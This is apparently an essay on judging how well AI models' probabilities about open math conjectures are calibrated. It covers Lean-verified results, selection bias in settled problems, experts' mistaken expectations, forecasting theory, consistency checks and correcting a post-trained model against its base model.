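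Labels from machine-checked proofs are more reliable than most human ones. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture, recalls an attempted proof from 2019 that turned out to be wrong. He accepts the new proof because Lean has checked it and experts have understood it.

People still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians were asking about. This is sometimes easy. One of OpenAI's results restricts where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, can equal zero. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error. But when they wrote, four days after OpenAI released results on 372 problems, nobody had confirmed that the formal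 statements in the release matched the original problems.

A bigger limitation for calibration is that only problems someone has settled have labels. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 with results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof at the time, so those proofs covered about 4% of the problems attempted. When a model fails to find a proof, the conjecture could still be true or false.

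Whether a conjecture gets settled can depend on whether it is true. Suppose that 3,000 of 4,000 conjectures are true, and that a model settles 8% of the true ones and 13% of the false ones, perhaps because a single counterexample can refute a conjecture. It would produce 240 proofs and 130 disproofs. About 35% of the settled conjectures would be false, compared with 25% of the whole set, so a model calibrated on the settled ones would underestimate how likely the rest are to be true.

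The real share of disproofs is similar to the one in this example. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers. Among the top 300, disproofs made up about a third of the solutions found by AI and about a third of those people had found over the previous decade. Nobody knows what share of the remaining conjectures is false.

### What the experts expected

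A model that learns from mathematicians' writing may also learn their expectations, including any that are wrong. One expectation now in doubt concerns the fastest way to multiply two n × n grids of numbers, which takes about n^ω steps for some exponent ω. Writing down the entries alone takes n² steps, so ω can't be less than 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the long-standing conjecture that ω is exactly 2. According to OpenAI, its model proved in November 2026 that ω is 9/4. For n = 10,000, an exponent of 2 gives 100 million steps and an exponent of 9/4 gives a billion, ignoring constant factors.

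In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) remembers colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written after OpenAI's October release, describes what experts had expected of several other problems.

| Question | Expectation, according to Aaronson | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do quantum computers have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data? | Most experts thought not | No |
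| Can programs with very little memory do without random choices? (L = BPL) | Hardly anyone doubted it | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, true? | Many doubted it | Yes |
| Can a quantum computer perform any quantum operation efficiently, given the right lookup table? | Most experts thought not | Yes |
| Is the exponent of matrix multiplication 2? | Many were extremely confident | No |

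The table can't show how often experts are wrong, because Aaronson recalled these opinions afterwards and wrote about the results that interested him most, so surprising results are more likely to appear. But the table does show that a model could match expert opinion perfectly and still be confidently wrong. If a model had given ω = 2 a 95% chance because mathematicians wrote as if it were true, its Brier score on that question would have been 0.90.

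A model could also have done better with the same text by weighing the published arguments instead of counting opinions. Aaronson had been sceptical of ω = 2 because he saw no strong argument for it, though he had no strong argument against it either. Such a model might have reached a similar view.

### Probabilities recorded in advance

The best evidence of calibration would be probabilities that a model gave to open problems before anyone settled them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, doesn't mention any. The company released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and statistics on how many problems it attempted. These help show what the model can prove, but not whether it could identify which conjectures were likely to be true.

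At least one person, Aaronson, has recorded how his confidence in an unproven conjecture changed. The conjecture, P ≠ NP, is that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He had put its probability at 97%, lowered it to 95% after AI systems refuted a related hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The last change moved the odds from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1, so he treated the new proofs as about 1.3 times as likely to appear if P ≠ NP is true as if it is false. That is a sensible way to update, but a single unsettled question can't show whether 96% is calibrated.

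Researchers could still obtain a similar record for models. GPT-6 Astra's training data ended on 30 April 2026, and Binder counts 95 of the 300 most-studied problems as resolved since May. Researchers could cut off the model's internet access and ask it how likely each conjecture was to be true, leaving out problems without a yes-or-no answer.

With about 95 problems, the margin of error for the share that proved true would be roughly ten points. If two-thirds were true, a forecaster that gave every conjecture a two-thirds chance would have a Brier score of 0.22, and one that gave every conjecture 90% would score 0.28. A model that scored clearly below 0.22 would have shown some ability to judge conjectures that nobody had yet settled.

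A model could also predict whether it will prove or disprove a conjecture within a given time. Researchers could score this prediction on every problem, because running out of time also counts as an outcome. However, success rates depend heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues compare the roughly 9% success rate in OpenAI's October release with 45% in an earlier announcement. A model that predicted 45% again would have been about 36 points too high.

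### A search that cannot settle the question

For some questions, evidence accumulates every month without bringing an answer much closer. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that searches using AI raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searchers examined roughly 10¹⁹ curves and found three with a rank of at least 32.

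These records are easy to verify. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists 32 solutions for one curve, and a computer can confirm that they fit the equation and are independent of one another. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

More searching of this kind can't answer that question. A curve of rank 33 would show only that any limit is at least 33. Failing to find one would be weak evidence of a limit, partly because all the new records come from a technique Elkies developed in 2006, which may miss curves of higher rank. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three record curves, thinks settling the question would take a new idea.

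If a model gives a 70% chance that the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit, nobody can yet score that probability. Researchers could instead ask for the probability that someone will find a curve of rank 33 by the end of 2027, and score the answer then. But a model could predict new records very well from the number of people searching and the speed of their computers, without knowing whether a limit exists.

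### Why forecasters need to see the outcomes

In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who reasons consistently and learns each outcome before making the next forecast must expect to be calibrated in the long run. The theorem concerns the forecaster's own expectations, so someone with bad assumptions could be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong.

Without feedback, even a forecaster who reasons correctly can expect to be miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster knows that a bent coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and considers both equally likely. If nobody reveals the results, the forecaster should give heads a 50% chance on every toss, despite knowing that the actual frequency over many tosses will be about 40 points higher or lower. After seeing a few tosses, the forecaster could switch to about 90% or 10%.

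Several open questions can depend on the same unknown. If 100 hypotheses in biology all depend on one untested theory, a model might give each of them a 50% chance. If all 100 then turned out to be true, its calibration error would be 50 percentage points even though its reasoning was sound. Testing a few of the hypotheses would let it correct its estimates for the rest.

Feedback can produce calibration without any understanding of the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who sees the outcomes can become calibrated on any sequence of events, including one designed to make the forecasts fail. The forecaster has to choose partly at random, because an opponent who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

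A simpler method, which Foster published a year later, shows how this works. The forecaster keeps a tally for each possible forecast, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If one of them has so far matched the frequency of rain on the days it was used, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts with errors in opposite directions. For example, it may have rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast and on fewer than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks between these two at random, so the opponent can't tell which is coming. A rainy day would help to correct the tally for 50%, and a dry day the tally for 40%.

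The method depends entirely on the tallies, so it offers no guarantee on questions that are never resolved. If a model gives 70% to each of ten open conjectures, all ten could be false, and the method would not correct the probabilities. Resolving some of the conjectures helps, but if false ones are easier to settle than true ones, the tallies will overstate the share that are false.

### Checking answers against each other

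When nobody can check a model's answers against the truth, researchers can still check whether the answers are consistent with one another. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this in 2023 as a way to test models that outperform people. They found, for example, that a very strong chess program could evaluate equivalent positions differently. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

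Paleka and other colleagues later applied the idea to language models that forecast events, and measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it one ticket per candidate, each paying a dollar if that candidate wins, for 60 cents apiece. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, so these checks can hint at forecast quality before the outcomes are known.

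The same checks work on open mathematical problems. If a model had given the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture an 80% chance of being true, but only a 60% chance to the limit on quantum computers that the conjecture implies, at least one of the numbers would have been wrong, and researchers could have known this before anyone had a proof.

Making the smallest correction that removes an inconsistency always improves the Brier score, but often by very little. Suppose a model gives a claim 90% and its opposite 20%. The two should add up to 100%, so the smallest correction subtracts 5 points from each, giving 85% and 15%. If the claim is true, the average Brier score falls from 0.025 to 0.0225. If it is false, the score falls from 0.725 to 0.7225, and the model is still almost completely wrong.

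A consistent model can be just as wrong. For example, a model that gave 97% to ω = 2 and 3% to ω > 2 would have passed this check.

### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

A model can also be compared with a less accurate but better calibrated one. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves when this comparison is certain to help, even if no right answers are available.

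In their example, two forecasters predict whether investments will double in value. The stronger one gives half of the investments a 10% chance and the other half 70%, an average of 40%. The weaker one always gives 50%, and we know it is calibrated, so half of the investments must double. The stronger forecaster's average is therefore 10 points too low. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction adds 10 points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%.

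This improves the stronger forecaster's Brier score by exactly 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two groups. If 30% of the first group and 70% of the second double in value, the original forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.23 and the corrected ones 0.22. The correction makes the second group's forecast worse, since 70% was exactly right, but it improves the first group's forecast by more.

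Kong and colleagues show that a guaranteed improvement is possible if and only if the two forecasters contradict each other in this way, meaning that no pattern of outcomes could make both calibrated. If the stronger forecaster had started with forecasts of 20% and 80%, there would have been no contradiction. Those forecasts could still have been badly wrong, for instance if half the investments in each group doubled, but comparing the two forecasters wouldn't have revealed the error.

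The researchers tested the method on three families of open models with about 8 billion parameters. In each family, the post-trained version was the stronger forecaster and the base version the weaker one. The table shows their expected calibration errors on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life.

| Model and questions | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, corrected |
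|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

The correction cut the error by more than 40% in every case, and by as much as 87%, with almost no change in accuracy. A substitute that gave every option the same probability reduced the error much less, so the base models were supplying useful information. Rescaling the models' confidence using labelled questions still gave a clearly better Brier score than the correction did in four of the six cases.

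The guarantee requires the weaker model to be calibrated on the same questions the stronger one answers. Kong and colleagues allow for some error if it is small compared with the disagreement between the models, and they suggest testing the weaker model on a few labelled questions when its calibration is in doubt. Nobody can run that test on open questions, because their correct answers are unknown. Base models are calibrated to text, which is mostly right about exam subjects.

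Where the text is misleading, the same correction can make forecasts much worse. In the earlier example, 79% of published hypotheses were true but only 30% of all those tested. Suppose a post-trained model has partly allowed for this, and gives 20% to half of the hypotheses and 60% to the other half, when the true rates are 15% and 45%. Its Brier score is 0.20. A base model that matches the published record gives every hypothesis 79%. If researchers treated the base model as calibrated, they would add 39 points to each of the post-trained model's forecasts to raise their average from 40% to 79%. The forecasts would become 59% and 99%, and the Brier score would rise to 0.43.

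Binder's count of disproofs might provide a safer reference for open mathematical problems. Suppose a model's probabilities for open conjectures average 90%, and researchers lower them all by 23 percentage points because only two-thirds of the settled conjectures were true. This would improve the Brier score if fewer than about 78% of the open conjectures are true, and worsen it otherwise. Mathematicians could reasonably disagree about which is more likely. If counterexamples are easier to find than proofs, open conjectures should be true more often than settled ones. But some false conjectures may remain open because their smallest counterexamples are too large for any search to find.
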